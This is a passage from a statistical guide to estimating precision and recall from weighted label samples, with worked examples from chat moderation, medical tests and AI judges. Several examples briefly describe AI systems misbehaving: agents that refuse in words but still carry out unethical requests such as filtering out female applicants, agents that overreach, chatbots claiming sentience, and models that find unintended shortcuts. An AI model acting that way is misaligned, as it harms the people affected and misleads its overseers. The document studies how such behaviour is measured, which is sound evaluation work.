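The repaired estimate is correct on average but has a high variance, because six conversations account for three-quarters of it. Its calculated sampling variance is about the same as 2,600 random labels would give, although it uses 10,000 matched ones. A sample of 500 matched conversations would include only 50 in other languages, and about three times in four, none of those 50 would be a missed positive.

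Matching on the user tends to cause an error in the opposite direction, because someone with one flagged conversation is more likely than most to have others that the classifier missed. Suppose the users with at least one flag wrote 10% of the rejected conversations, and that these contain half of the missed positives. The false omission rate among these conversations is 1,980/99,000, or 2%, and applying it to the whole rejected pool gives a recall of 28.8%. If the operator instead counts only the misses among these users, recall is 8,000/9,980, or 80.2%, which is correct for users who have been flagged but too high for the service as a whole.

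Weighting cannot correct this sample, because 891,000 rejected conversations came from users with no flagged conversation to match and so had no chance of selection. Matching on language can cause the same problem. If the classifier cannot process a language and never flags anything in it, the matched sample will contain nothing in that language, even though recall there is zero. The operator must then draw a separate random sample from the unmatched group or state that the estimate excludes it.

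Groups can also drop out during labelling. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) checked a language model's judgement of whether chatbot conversations had completed the user's task. Two authors labelled 300 conversations, with equal numbers from each of the model's three labels, then reweighted the results to correct for the equal split. They estimated that one of them would agree with the model on 72% of the whole collection and the other on 81%. However, they could skip conversations that were not in English, so these estimates assume that the model did equally well on those.

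When flags come in bursts, matching on dates overrepresents the days of a spam wave or a news event. Weighting by day corrects this as long as every day had a flag. Matching on several features at once makes it more likely that some combinations have no flags. Ten languages, five length bands and thirty days make 1,500 combinations, and 10,000 flagged conversations would leave many of them empty or nearly so.

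Some matching procedures involve no random draw. For each flagged conversation, software can pick the rejected one with the most similar text. Every other rejected conversation then has no chance of selection, so even a complete log of the procedure would not yield usable weights. Because the sample contains only rejected conversations that resemble flagged ones, it also shares the problems of a sample from just below the threshold.

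### Near misses

Items that score slightly below the threshold are attractive to label because a reasonably good classifier's missed positives tend to be there. Suppose 49,500 of the invented service's rejected conversations are such near misses, and they contain 2,970 of the 3,960 missed positives. An operator who labelled 500 of them at random would find about 30 missed positives, compared with about two in a random 500 from the whole rejected pool.

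The sample estimates a false omission rate of 6% within the band. Applying that rate to the whole pool gives 59,400 missed positives and a recall of 11.9%. Counting only the misses in the band gives a recall of 8,000/10,970, or 72.9%. The other 940,500 conversations have a false omission rate of only about 0.1%, but they contain 990 missed positives, so the true recall is 66.9%. The second estimate is closer because the band holds most of the misses, but the near-miss sample provides no evidence of that.

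Apart from sampling error, the second calculation gives an upper limit on recall, because it leaves out misses outside the band, which can only lower recall. The gap between recall and this limit depends on the confident misses, the positives to which the classifier gives very low scores. These are often the misses an operator most needs to know about, such as messages in unfamiliar slang. If rule-breakers found a phrasing that moved half of the band's missed positives down to the lowest scores, true recall would still be 66.9%, but the estimate from near misses would rise from 72.9% to 84.3%, and someone tracking only that estimate would think the classifier had improved.

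To use near misses for estimation, the operator treats the band of scores just below the threshold as one stratum and draws a second random sample from the rejected items below that band. Besides the logged scores, the operator must record the band's limits and the number of rejected items inside and below it.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) follows this approach on a very small scale. The paper uses three automated judges to detect particular kinds of overreach by AI agents. For each judge, an annotator checked ten transcripts without seeing the verdicts: four that the judge had marked positive, three negative and three borderline. The paper then weights precision and recall by the sizes of these strata. The annotator agreed with one judge on all ten transcripts, drawn from 300, so that judge's estimated precision and recall were both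 100%. The weighting is right, but three clear negatives are weak evidence. If the judge were wrong about 30% of clear negatives overall, a sample of three would still contain no errors about a third of the time.

### An audit of a Polish newspaper index

*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (Landowska, Kłopotek and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger audit with near misses. The index measures how often newspapers write about uncertain economic policy. A program flags articles that contain at least one word from each of three lists, on the economy, policy and uncertainty. It flagged 23,357 of the 1,986,139 articles in six newspapers. The near misses are the 4,054 articles with words from the economy and uncertainty lists but none from the policy list.

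For each newspaper, the researchers drew 20 months at random and, within each month, four flagged articles and one near miss. The full sample had 480 flagged articles and 120 near misses. Three annotators judged the articles in mixed order without knowing which were which. They confirmed 337 of the flagged articles, a precision of 70.2%, and found that 34 of the near misses were also about economic policy uncertainty. Each flagged article had a weight of 48.66 and each near miss a weight of 33.78. These weights are approximate, because an article in a small newspaper was more likely to be selected than one in a large newspaper. The approximation seems to have little effect on precision, which was 70.6% when the researchers weighted the newspapers by volume.

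Landowska and colleagues did not report recall because they considered 120 near misses too few for a usable confidence interval. They instead reported a "gross error rate" of 29.6%, which is the number of false positives plus missed positives as a share of all articles with economy and uncertainty words. They used this rate to compare versions of their word lists. Near misses are well suited to that comparison because the versions differed mainly in what they counted as a policy word.

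The decision was right, but sample size is probably the lesser reason for it. Multiplying the counts by their weights gives about 16,400 true positives and 1,150 missed positives, which puts recall at 93% among articles with economy and uncertainty words. If the 120 near misses were a simple random sample, the uncertainty would be only about two percentage points either way. The greater problem is that the other 1,958,728 articles had no chance of selection, and labelling ten times as many near misses would not have fixed that. These articles include any that expressed doubts about a tax reform without using a word from the uncertainty list, which consists almost entirely of forms of one Polish word. If one in a thousand of the unsampled articles were relevant, overall recall would be 84%, and if one in a hundred were, it would be 44%.

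### What matched and near-miss samples are good for

A sample that is unsuitable for estimating recall can be the best choice for other work, such as training. A classifier trained on flagged positives and random negatives may learn to flag English text because most of its positives are in English. Negatives matched on language prevent this, and near misses provide difficult cases on both sides of the boundary. The model's scores will then reflect the training mix, so the developer has to recalibrate them before using them as probabilities.

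Matched and near-miss samples also help explain why a classifier fails. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deliberate selection when exploring transcripts of AI systems. Analysts can oversample rare but critical categories, such as mental-health crises, and pick out runs that hit a length limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps, which may mean the model found an unintended shortcut. A developer can learn what to fix from thirty near misses with the same cause, but not how often the problem occurs.

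Matching is most useful for holding a distracting feature constant. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) tested whether classifiers that detect fallacious arguments respond to the fallacy or only to the argument's form, such as an appeal to an expert, which can be sound or unsound. It matched the fallacies with valid arguments of the same form, and three annotators checked a sample of these without seeing the classifier's output. A classifier wrongly flagged 30 of the 53 confirmed valid arguments from one data set (56.6%), compared with 16.6% of the data set's own negatives. The difference is good evidence that the classifier relied heavily on form. The 56.6% would apply to real comments only if every valid argument in them had the form of a common fallacy.

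An analyst who has matched flagged and rejected items on a feature can't learn about that feature by comparing the two groups. After matching on language, both groups are 90% English, so the comparison no longer shows that the classifier flags English items disproportionately.

### Keeping every known positive

When the true labels already exist, researchers can keep all the positives and sample only the negatives. Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) did this in *AMLworld-Compact* for AMLworld, a synthetic set of bank transactions labelled for money laundering. They wanted to reduce the cost of running language models, which needed a separate prompt for each of over a million test transactions. The larger of their two compact sets has all 1,251 illicit transactions and 2,502 of the 1,014,418 legitimate ones, so it is 271 times smaller than the full test set.

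Scores from other models guided the choice of legitimate transactions for the compact set. The 363 with the highest scores, which a classifier is most likely to flag wrongly, were all included with a weight of one. The rest were drawn at random from three bands of difficulty and have larger weights. Recall on the compact set is exact because the set contains every positive. Precision and F1 are estimates because they depend on the number of false alarms among a million legitimate transactions, which the set only samples.

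The weights change the results greatly. A program that flagged everything would have a precision of 33.3% on the compact set without weights and 0.123% with them. The weighted figure is its true precision on the full test. Seven language models had unweighted precision between 31.6% and 34.1%. After weighting, their precision was between 0.94 and 1.03 times that of flagging everything, so they had almost no ability to pick out the illicit transactions. Their unweighted F1 scores of 41% to 51% could have been mistaken for a sign of moderate skill.

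Nitarach and colleagues built the strata with one type of model and evaluated another, to test the design on a classifier that had not guided the selection. The typical error in F1 was at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 points when they drew the legitimate transactions uniformly. The 95% confidence intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide on average. In the larger set, each legitimate transaction from outside the high-scoring group represents about 474 others on average, so a few unexpected false alarms can change the estimate greatly.

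The operator of a live service cannot build such a set, or one balanced by true class, because nobody has identified the missed positives. The method is useful for comparing new models on an old, fully labelled data set.

### Balanced checks of AI safety classifiers

Researchers who classify chatbot conversations for signs of harm often check the labels on a sample with equal numbers of flagged and rejected items. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. A language model checked each message for 28 features, such as suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. For each feature, they labelled 10 messages that the model had flagged and 10 random messages, 560 in all. The random messages could include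 flagged ones, so they are not strictly a sample of rejected items, but the difference is negligible for rare features.

The model agreed with the majority of the human labellers on 77.9% of the 560 messages. Since the two halves are equal, this is the average of the model's precision and its accuracy on random messages, each averaged over the 28 features. Average precision must be at least 55.8%, which is what it would be if the model had been right about every random message. The 77.9% does not estimate accuracy over all 391,562 messages, because the messages marked for a rare feature make up much less than half of them.

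The sample provides almost no information about recall for the rare features. The model marked 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and two authors read all of them and confirmed 69, a precision of 85.2%. Even if the model had missed ten such messages for each one it found, ten random messages would probably have contained none of them. Moore and colleagues chose a strict cut-off for this feature to favour precision, which makes missed messages more likely, so their count of 69 is best read as a minimum.

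*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes a detector of psychological risk factors in chatbot responses. On a class-balanced, stratified sample, one annotator agreed with the language model's labels in 92.4% of 2,959 decisions. The paper states that the figures "characterize agreement under targeted sampling rather than population-level label accuracy".

Reweighting a deliberately unbalanced sample can give estimates for the production traffic as a whole. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) sampled 200 positives and 1,000 negatives for each category of harmful content, because such content is rare in production, and reported weighted disagreements per thousand conversations. Like accuracy, though, this figure can look good for a rare category even when most positives are missed, so the operator still needs recall.

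## Computing precision and recall with sampling weights

If an operator drew the labelled items at random within each pool, they can remove the distortion with simple arithmetic, using only the labels and the sizes of the two pools.

1. Record how many flagged and rejected items the target population contains. The invented chat service has 10,000 and 990,000.
2. Draw items at random within each pool, and have people label every item drawn. In the matched sample, that is 500 from each pool.
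3. Divide each pool's size by the number of items labelled from it. This gives the sampling weights, 20 and 1,980.
4. Sort the labelled items into the four cells of the confusion matrix and add up the weights in each cell.
5. Calculate the metrics from the four estimated totals.

| | Labelled | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, truly positive | 400 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Flagged, truly negative | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
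| Rejected, truly positive | 2 | 1,980 | 3,960 |
| Rejected, truly negative | 498 | 1,980 | 986,040 |

Recall is 8,000/11,960, or 66.9%, compared with the naive estimate of 99.5%. Weighting removes the bias caused by unequal sampling, but not chance variation. The totals match the true counts exactly only because this sample contains the average number of each kind of item. With one missed positive in the sample instead of two, estimated recall would be 80.2%, and with three it would be 57.4%.

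The weights don't affect precision here, because every flagged item has the same weight. They matter when flagged items had unequal chances of selection. Suppose again that 96% of the 5,000 highest-scored flags and 64% of the other 5,000 are correct, and that the operator labels 400 from the upper half and 100 from the lower. The labellers would confirm about 384 and 64, so the unweighted precision would be 89.6%. Weighting each upper-half item by 12.5 and each lower-half item by 50 gives 4,800 and 3,200 estimated true positives. Together these are 8,000 of the 10,000 flags, which gives the correct precision of 80%.

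### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Statisticians call the weighted sum in step 4 the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a paper from 1952. Let Yᵢ be 1 if item i belongs to the cell of interest, such as the missed positives, and 0 otherwise. The estimated total is

Ŷ = Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the labelled items,

where πᵢ is the item's inclusion probability. A short proof that this is right on average appears in the encyclopedia article by Montaquila and Kalton, *Sampling from Finite Populations*. Item i enters the sample with probability πᵢ and then contributes Yᵢ/πᵢ to the sum. Otherwise it contributes nothing. Its average contribution is therefore πᵢ × Yᵢ/πᵢ = Yᵢ, and adding these up over the population gives the true total.

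The proof treats the true labels as fixed and the sampling as the only source of randomness, so it holds however bad the classifier is. It also holds if the operator draws users at random and labels all their conversations, because the chance that two items enter the sample together affects the variance of the estimate but not its average. The proof requires only that πᵢ is above zero for every item.

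An item's inclusion probability must account for every way the item could enter the sample. Suppose the operator supplements the 500 conversations drawn from the whole rejected pool with 1,000 drawn at random from the 49,500 near misses just below the threshold. Either draw could now select a near miss, with a combined probability of about 0.0207, so its weight is 48.3 whichever draw selected it. If the operator kept the weights from the separate draws (49.5 and 1,980) and summed over both samples, the near misses would be counted twice.

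Estimated recall can be biased even when the totals used to compute it are unbiased, because recall is a ratio. In the example, finding one fewer missed positive than expected raises estimated recall by 13.3 percentage points, while finding one more lowers it by only 9.5. Averaged over all possible samples of 500 rejected conversations, with the true positives held at 8,000, the estimate is about 70.5%, or 3.6 points too high. With samples of 10,000, the bias falls to about 0.2 points. Accuracy, prevalence and the false omission rate don't have this bias because their denominators are known pool sizes.

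### The Begg–Greenes correction

The correction that Begg and Greenes published for medical tests in 1983 is the same arithmetic. Suppose n₁ patients test positive and n₀ negative, doctors perform the definitive check on v₁ and v₀ of them, and s₁ and s₀ of those checked have the disease. In Alonzo's account, Begg and Greenes used Bayes' rule to derive

recall = s₁(n₁/v₁) / [s₁(n₁/v₁) + s₀(n₀/v₀)].

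The fractions n₁/v₁ and n₀/v₀ are sampling weights, since each divides a group's size by the number checked in that group. In the study of chest pain described earlier, the weights are 80/50 = 1.6 for patients with a positive stress test and 407/28 = 14.5 for the others. The 43 diseased patients with a positive test then represent 69, and the 15 with a negative test represent 218, so weighting lowers the estimated recall from 74.1% to 24.0%.

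Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, divide by the fraction checked instead of multiplying by a sampling weight, which gives the same result. In their invented example, 75 of 100 patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, and 50 of them have cancer. Of 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. Dividing 50 by 0.75 and 5 by 0.1 gives about 67 cancer cases among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so recall is 57%. Counting only the biopsied patients would give 91%.

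*Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) lists Begg–Greenes and inverse probability weighting as separate methods. With a single yes-or-no test, the two are algebraically identical if the analyst estimates each patient's chance of being checked as the fraction checked among patients with the same test result. Both did worst in the simulation with 200 patients, about 20 of them ill, where each had an average error in recall of −6.3 percentage points.

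When the weights come from doctors' decisions instead of a random draw, the correction needs an assumption that statisticians call "missing at random": among patients with the same test result, those with and without the disease were equally likely to be checked. The assumption fails if doctors also relied on symptoms that nobody recorded. Suppose reviewers at the chat service chose rejected conversations by instinct and were twice as likely to choose a positive one as a negative one. The correction would roughly double the estimated number of missed positives, and recall would appear to be about 50%.

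The data cannot show whether the assumption holds, and without it they may barely narrow the range of possible recall values. In the chest pain study, recall would be 9.8% if all 379 unexamined patients with a negative stress test had the disease and none of the 30 with a positive test did. It would be 83.0% if all of those 30 had the disease and none of the 379 did.

A prostate cancer study shows how much an estimate can depend on one patient under this assumption. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed 403 men who each had three screening tests. Men with any positive result were offered a biopsy. Of the 221 men with three negative results, one had a biopsy, because separate software had found a suspicious area on his scan. The Begg–Greenes method applies his result to all 221, so it would count 221 cancers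 in that group if he had cancer and none if he did not. Day and colleagues repeat the advice to check a random share of patients who test negative, which would make the assumption true by design.

If the reasons for each check were recorded, the analyst can calculate weights separately for each combination of reasons, as Day and colleagues did for combinations of test results. Otherwise, the analyst has to guess the weights, which is also a problem with labels from user reports and appeals.

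### A test against fully reviewed records

The design that Tang and colleagues propose for searches of health records uses weights of one for flagged patients, because clinicians review all of their charts. The clinicians also review a simple random sample of m of the N₋ rejected patients. If they find a true positives among the flagged patients and c missed positives in the sample, then

estimated missed positives = c × N₋/m

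recall = a / (a + c × N₋/m).

The estimated true negatives are the rest of the rejected pool, and specificity and accuracy follow from the four totals. All the sampling error in recall comes from c. With p = c/m, the estimated variance of the number of missed positives is

N₋² × (1 − m/N₋) × p(1 − p)/(m − 1).

The finite-population correction, 1 − m/N₋, falls to zero as the reviewed sample grows to include the whole pool. Tang and colleagues convert this variance into a variance for recall and build an interval on a transformed scale so that its endpoints stay between 0% and 100%.

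They also give a method for choosing m before the review starts. The researcher adds up the algorithm's predicted probabilities in each pool to get a rough expected count for each cell of the confusion matrix. The researcher then uses these counts to project the interval's width for several feasible values of m, and picks the smallest m that meets the target width. Poor predictions can lead to a sample of the wrong size.

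An optional adaptive step tries to get more precision from the same number of charts:

- The researcher divides the rejected pool into strata by predicted risk, and clinicians review a random pilot sample from the whole pool.
- The pilot gives an estimated miss rate for each stratum, calculated as (misses + ½)/(charts + 1) so that no stratum's rate is zero.
- The researcher works out the Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum charts in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its estimated miss rate.
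- If continuing at random would have a projected variance more than 1.1 times that of the Neyman allocation, the remaining charts follow the allocation. Otherwise the random sampling continues.

Because the pilot's results influence the later draw, the final estimate averages two unbiased estimates of the missed positives. One uses the pilot alone. The other adds the misses found in the pilot to a weighted estimate of the misses among the charts still unreviewed after it. Each estimate's share of the average depends only on the sizes of the pool and samples, so the average is also unbiased.

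In Tang and colleagues' simulations, with 2,000 cohorts per scenario, the weighted estimate from a simple random sample overstated recall by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 12.9 for the naive analysis. The remaining bias is the ratio bias described above. For specificity and accuracy, the weighted estimates were off by less than a thousandth of a point. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 94.1% to 96.1% of cases, depending on the metric and design, but those for recall were about 23 points wide on average. The adaptive step reduced error and interval width by roughly 4% when predicted risk was strongly predictive of misses, and by almost nothing when it was uninformative.

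A further simulation deliberately violated the sampling design. Within each risk stratum, patients with the disease had 1.2 times the odds of being selected for the second phase compared with patients without it. Even this mild preference lowered the recall estimates and made the intervals less reliable.

The application used an algorithm that detects the return of breast cancer from diagnosis codes, treatments and other records. Clinicians at Duke University had reviewed the charts of all 3,336 eligible patients, so Tang and colleagues knew the true recall and could test the method by pretending that most of the charts were unread. They did this for cancers that returned within three, four and five years, using only patients with enough follow-up, and drew 500 samples for each period. The table shows the results for simple random sampling, with the expected number of misses calculated from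 the published rates.

| | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,503 | 2,051 | 1,649 |
| Rejected charts sampled | 125 | 150 | 175 |
| Expected misses in the sample | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Precision | 50.0% | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| True recall | 63.0% | 64.7% | 67.9% |
| Average estimate of recall | 65.5% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Middle 95% of estimates | 45.2–87.2% | 49.1–93.6% | 55.6–85.1% |
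| Intervals containing true recall | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

This is good evidence that the weighting works on real records, where misses need not follow a simple statistical model. But estimates from small samples can vary widely. A hospital would draw one sample, not 500, and for the three-year period it could easily have reported a recall of 50% or 80%. The intervals for recall reflected this uncertainty, but those for accuracy at four years contained the true value only 87.6% of the time.

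The adaptive step did not consistently reduce the error in estimated recall. It switched to the Neyman allocation in 11.8%, 23.4% and 46.2% of the samples for the three periods, and the typical error was slightly smaller at four years and slightly larger at three and five. Even if the miss rates had been known exactly, the allocation would have cut the variance by only about 7% to 19%. A simple random sample is therefore a sensible default unless there is good evidence that the scores separate the misses from the other rejected items.

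The chat service would need more labels than the hospital to estimate recall equally accurately. About 1.7% of the patients rejected at three years were misses, compared with 0.4% of the rejected conversations, so 125 rejected patients' charts contain about as many misses as 500 rejected conversations.

### Reweighting an automated judge's labels

The same method works with more than two pools. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models with access to workplace software would carry out unethical requests, such as filtering out female job applicants. A language model judge sorted 16,822 responses, each containing a substantive software command, into four categories. One of the researchers then labelled 83 of these responses without knowing which model had produced each one. The table gives rounded response counts and the weights calculated from them.

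| Judge's category | All responses | Labelled by a person | Weight | Harmful according to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 14,500 | 24 | 604 | 21 |
| Refused in words but acted | 1,440 | 21 | 69 | 17 |
| Used the software to report or refuse | 680 | 25 | 27 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 13 | 15 | 2 |

The judge counted the first two categories as harmful, and these make up 94.8% of all responses. The person found 40 of the 83 sampled responses harmful, or 48.2%, but that figure mostly reflects how many responses were sampled from each category. Weighting gives an estimate of 82.5%, with a 95% interval from 69.4% to 92.9%. Almost all of the drop from 94.8% comes from three responses that the judge put under "complied" and the person considered harmless. The interval is so wide because each of these represents about 604 others.

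Weighting raises the judge's measured recall, whereas it lowered the chat service's. In the 83 responses, the judge caught 38 of the 40 harmful ones, or 95.0%. With the weights, recall is about 99.8%, because the sample contained a much larger fraction of the responses the judge had called harmless than of those it had called harmful. The judge's precision rises slightly, from 84.4% to 86.9%.

All 83 responses were in Portuguese, so responses in the benchmark's other four languages had no chance of selection. Bonás and colleagues state that the calculation with these weights assumes the judge makes the same errors in every language, and they present the results as sensitivity estimates. Random sampling across all five languages would have avoided this assumption. The interval does not include the uncertainty from the assumption or from relying on one person's labels.

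### Checks that expose an error

A mistake in the weights is easy to miss because the calculation still runs and gives a plausible percentage. Comparing the weighted sample with known facts about the population can catch many of these mistakes.

The weights in each pool should add up to the pool's size. In the matched sample, 500 × 20 is 10,000 and 500 × 1,980 is 990,000. If labellers could not open 20 of the rejected conversations and the operator kept the old weight, the sum would be only 950,400. Montaquila and Kalton describe the usual remedy, which is to increase the weights of similar items that did get a label. Here the weight would become 990,000/480, or 2,062.5, assuming the unopened conversations resemble the labelled ones. A system that decides at random whether to sample each conversation as it arrives will not draw exactly 500, so its weights should add up to the pool's size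 only approximately.

The weighted sample should also reproduce other known counts. Suppose 495,000 of the rejected conversations in the log are in English, as are 350 of the 500 labelled ones. The weighted total for English is 693,000, far more than chance would explain, so the sampling probably favoured English. A small discrepancy is normal, and the operator can correct it by adjusting the weights to match the known totals. This may also make the estimate more precise.

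The metrics must also be consistent with one another. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) presents a free calculator for the Begg–Greenes correction and demonstrates it on an invented matched sample. An algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients, and reviewers check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients. Weighting the flagged patients by 2 and the unflagged ones by 20 correctly reduces recall from 94.2% to 62.0%. However, the paper gives the true prevalence as 9.1%, which is the share of patients flagged. Its estimated totals include 158 patients with the disease, which is a prevalence of 14.4%.

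Finally, the operator should check the full population list, not only the labelled items, for items that had no chance of selection. Adding up the weights may not reveal them. If a script drew all 500 rejected conversations from the near misses but gave each a weight of 1,980, the weights would still add up to 990,000. Comparing the sample's scores with those of the full rejected pool would reveal the mistake, because near misses make up 5% of the pool but would make up 100% of the sample.

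## Confidence intervals when few missed positives are found

Correct weights make an estimate right on average over all the samples an operator might draw, but the operator draws only one. Suppose people have labelled all 10,000 flagged conversations in the invented chat service and found 8,000 true positives. They have also labelled a random sample of 500 rejected conversations. Each missed positive in the sample represents 1,980 missed positives among all rejected conversations.

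| Missed positives among 500 | How often this happens | Estimated recall | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 100% | 52–100% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 80.2% | 42–99% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 66.9% | 36–94% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 57.4% | 32–87% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 50.3% | 28–79% |
| 5 or more | 5.2% | 44.7% or less | |

The true recall is 66.9% in every row, but about one operator in seven would report 100%. With only 100 rejected conversations labelled, two operators in three would report 100%. Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that this gives people who evaluate their own system a perverse incentive to keep the sample small, because a small sample is less likely to contain a missed positive.

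A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The percentage it actually achieves is called its coverage. Many common methods have poor coverage when the sample contains few missed positives.

### Exact bounds

If a share p of the rejected pool is positive, the chance that 500 random items include no positives is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or 0.597%. With a larger share, a sample would contain no positives less than 5% of the time, so the operator can rule out a larger share with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, the rejected pool contains at most about 5,900 missed positives, and recall is at least 8,000/13,900, or about 57%. The rule of three approximates the upper limit on the share as 3/n when n labelled items include no positives.

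The table gives 52% for the same result because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which makes each limit more conservative.

With two misses in the sample, the upper limit on p is 1.44%, the value at which a sample would contain two or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.048%, the value at which a sample would contain two or more misses only 2.5% of the time. These limits correspond to about 14,200 and 480 missed positives, or recall of 36% and 94%.

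This is the Clopper–Pearson interval. It is called "exact" because its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true share is. Coverage is usually higher because the number of misses must be a whole number. In the chat service, coverage is 98.4%.

The calculation uses the binomial distribution, which treats the pool as infinite. The hypergeometric distribution describes sampling without replacement from a finite pool, and inverting it in the same way gives slightly tighter limits. The difference here is about two missed positives in 5,900, but it matters when people label a large share of the pool.

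### Four other methods

The next table compares the exact interval with four alternatives, again treating the 8,000 true positives as known. The last column shows each interval's coverage in the chat service.

| Method | No misses | One miss | Two misses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 52–100% | 42–99% | 36–94% | 98% |
| Normal approximation | 100–100% | 49–111% | 36–98% | 81% |
| Log-ratio | undefined | 36–97% | 34–89% | 81% |
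| Bayesian, half prior | 62–100% | 46–97% | 39–91% | 98% |
| Bootstrap | 100–100% | 57–100% | 45–100% | 86% |

The normal approximation adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. If F is the estimated number of true positives and M the estimated number of missed ones, the variance of recall is approximately

[M² × Var(F) + F² × Var(M)] / (F + M)⁴.

The resulting interval is symmetric, although the uncertainty is not, so it can extend above 100%. If the sample contains no misses, both M and its estimated variance are zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

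The log-ratio method uses the fact that recall equals 1/(1 + M/F). The logarithm of M/F has a more symmetric distribution than recall does. If people find k₀ misses among n₀ rejected items and k₁ true positives among n₁ flagged items, and sample the two pools independently, its standard error is approximately

√(1/k₀ − 1/n₀ + 1/k₁ − 1/n₁).

The operator computes an interval for the logarithm and converts its ends back to recall, which keeps them between 0% and 100%. If 500 labels from the rejected pool include 2 misses and 500 from the flagged pool include 400 true positives, the rejected pool contributes 0.498 to the sum under the root and the flagged pool 0.0005, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the two misses. The method fails when k₀ is zero, because 1/k₀ is then undefined. Deciding in advance to use the exact interval in that case would raise coverage in the example from 81%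 to 95%.

Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the labels, and update it using the labels. Webber's preferred version uses a "half prior", which in effect adds half a positive and half a negative to the sample from each pool. It draws 40,000 pairs of plausible values for the true and missed positives, calculates recall for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When the sample contains no misses, Webber sets the upper limit to 100%. In that case, switching to a uniform prior, which treats every possible share of missed positives as equally likely, lowers the bottom of the interval from 62% to 52%.

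The bootstrap imitates repeated sampling by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the labelled items. For a two-pool estimate, the operator resamples flagged and rejected items separately, recalculates recall each time and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the rejected sample has no misses, no resample can have any, so every resample gives a recall of 100%.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) proposes adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling. Its simulations support this for simple proportions. With a true value of 95% and 20 relevant items, intervals from the ordinary bootstrap and the normal approximation contained the true value only 66% of the time, while those from the adjusted bootstrap contained it about 95% of the time or more. The Wilson and Agresti–Coull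 intervals, which make a similar adjustment by formula, also performed well. They suit precision, which is a simple proportion of the flagged items.

Recall is a simple proportion only if every labelled positive had the same chance of selection. The two-pool sample contains about 402 positives, 400 of them from the flagged pool. With a recall of 66.9% and a sample size of 402, the textbook formula would give an interval of 62–71%, which is far too narrow. Adding artificial observations is also risky, because one artificial miss in the rejected sample represents almost 2,000 conversations.

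### Webber's comparison of recall intervals

Webber tested nine methods on simulated document searches. Each of the three scenarios had 1,000 populations, with 1,000 samples from each population. The legal scenario, with 500,000 to 50 million documents and few relevant ones, is most like the chat service. In the small-collection scenario, people labelled up to half of the retrieved documents and up to 30% of the others. The table shows average coverage for seven of the methods.

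| Method | Broad mix | Legal | Small collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula for a proportion | 90% | 70% | 93% |
| Normal approximation | 94% | 86% | 93% |
| Normal, adding one to each count | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Normal, adding two to each count | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Koopman's interval for a ratio of proportions | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Bayesian, ignoring the finite pool | 95% | 95% | 92% |
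| Bayesian, half prior, finite pool | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Adding two to each count, as in the Agresti–Coull interval, made the normal approximation worse in the legal scenario because it overstated the number of missed documents and so understated recall. The normal approximation was also less reliable in that scenario than its average coverage suggests. Its coverage for individual populations typically differed from 95% by about 20 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the recommended Bayesian method.

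Webber also recalculated intervals for a 2009 evaluation of legal search systems. For a team with an estimated recall of 77.8%, the normal approximation gave an interval of 48.5% to 107%, even though the team was known to have missed relevant documents. The Bayesian interval was 45.1% to 92.8%. For a team on another topic, the normal approximation gave an interval of 83% to 90%, and the Bayesian interval was 62% to 88%.

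An operator who promises a regulator that recall is above some level needs the guaranteed coverage of an exact bound. For routine monitoring, coverage only needs to be right on average, so Webber's Bayesian interval is a good default, provided the operator states the prior.

### Cronin and Vickers's simulation

In Cronin and Vickers's hypothetical screening study, a few patients can change the estimated recall substantially. Biopsies of 40 patients with normal scans found five cancers. Each represents ten cancers among all patients with normal scans, which gives a corrected recall of 57%. With four cancers found, the recall would be 63%, with three 69%, with two 77%, with one 87% and with none 100%. A 95% interval for the proportion of these patients with cancer runs from 4% to 27%, which corresponds to a recall between roughly 40% and 80%.

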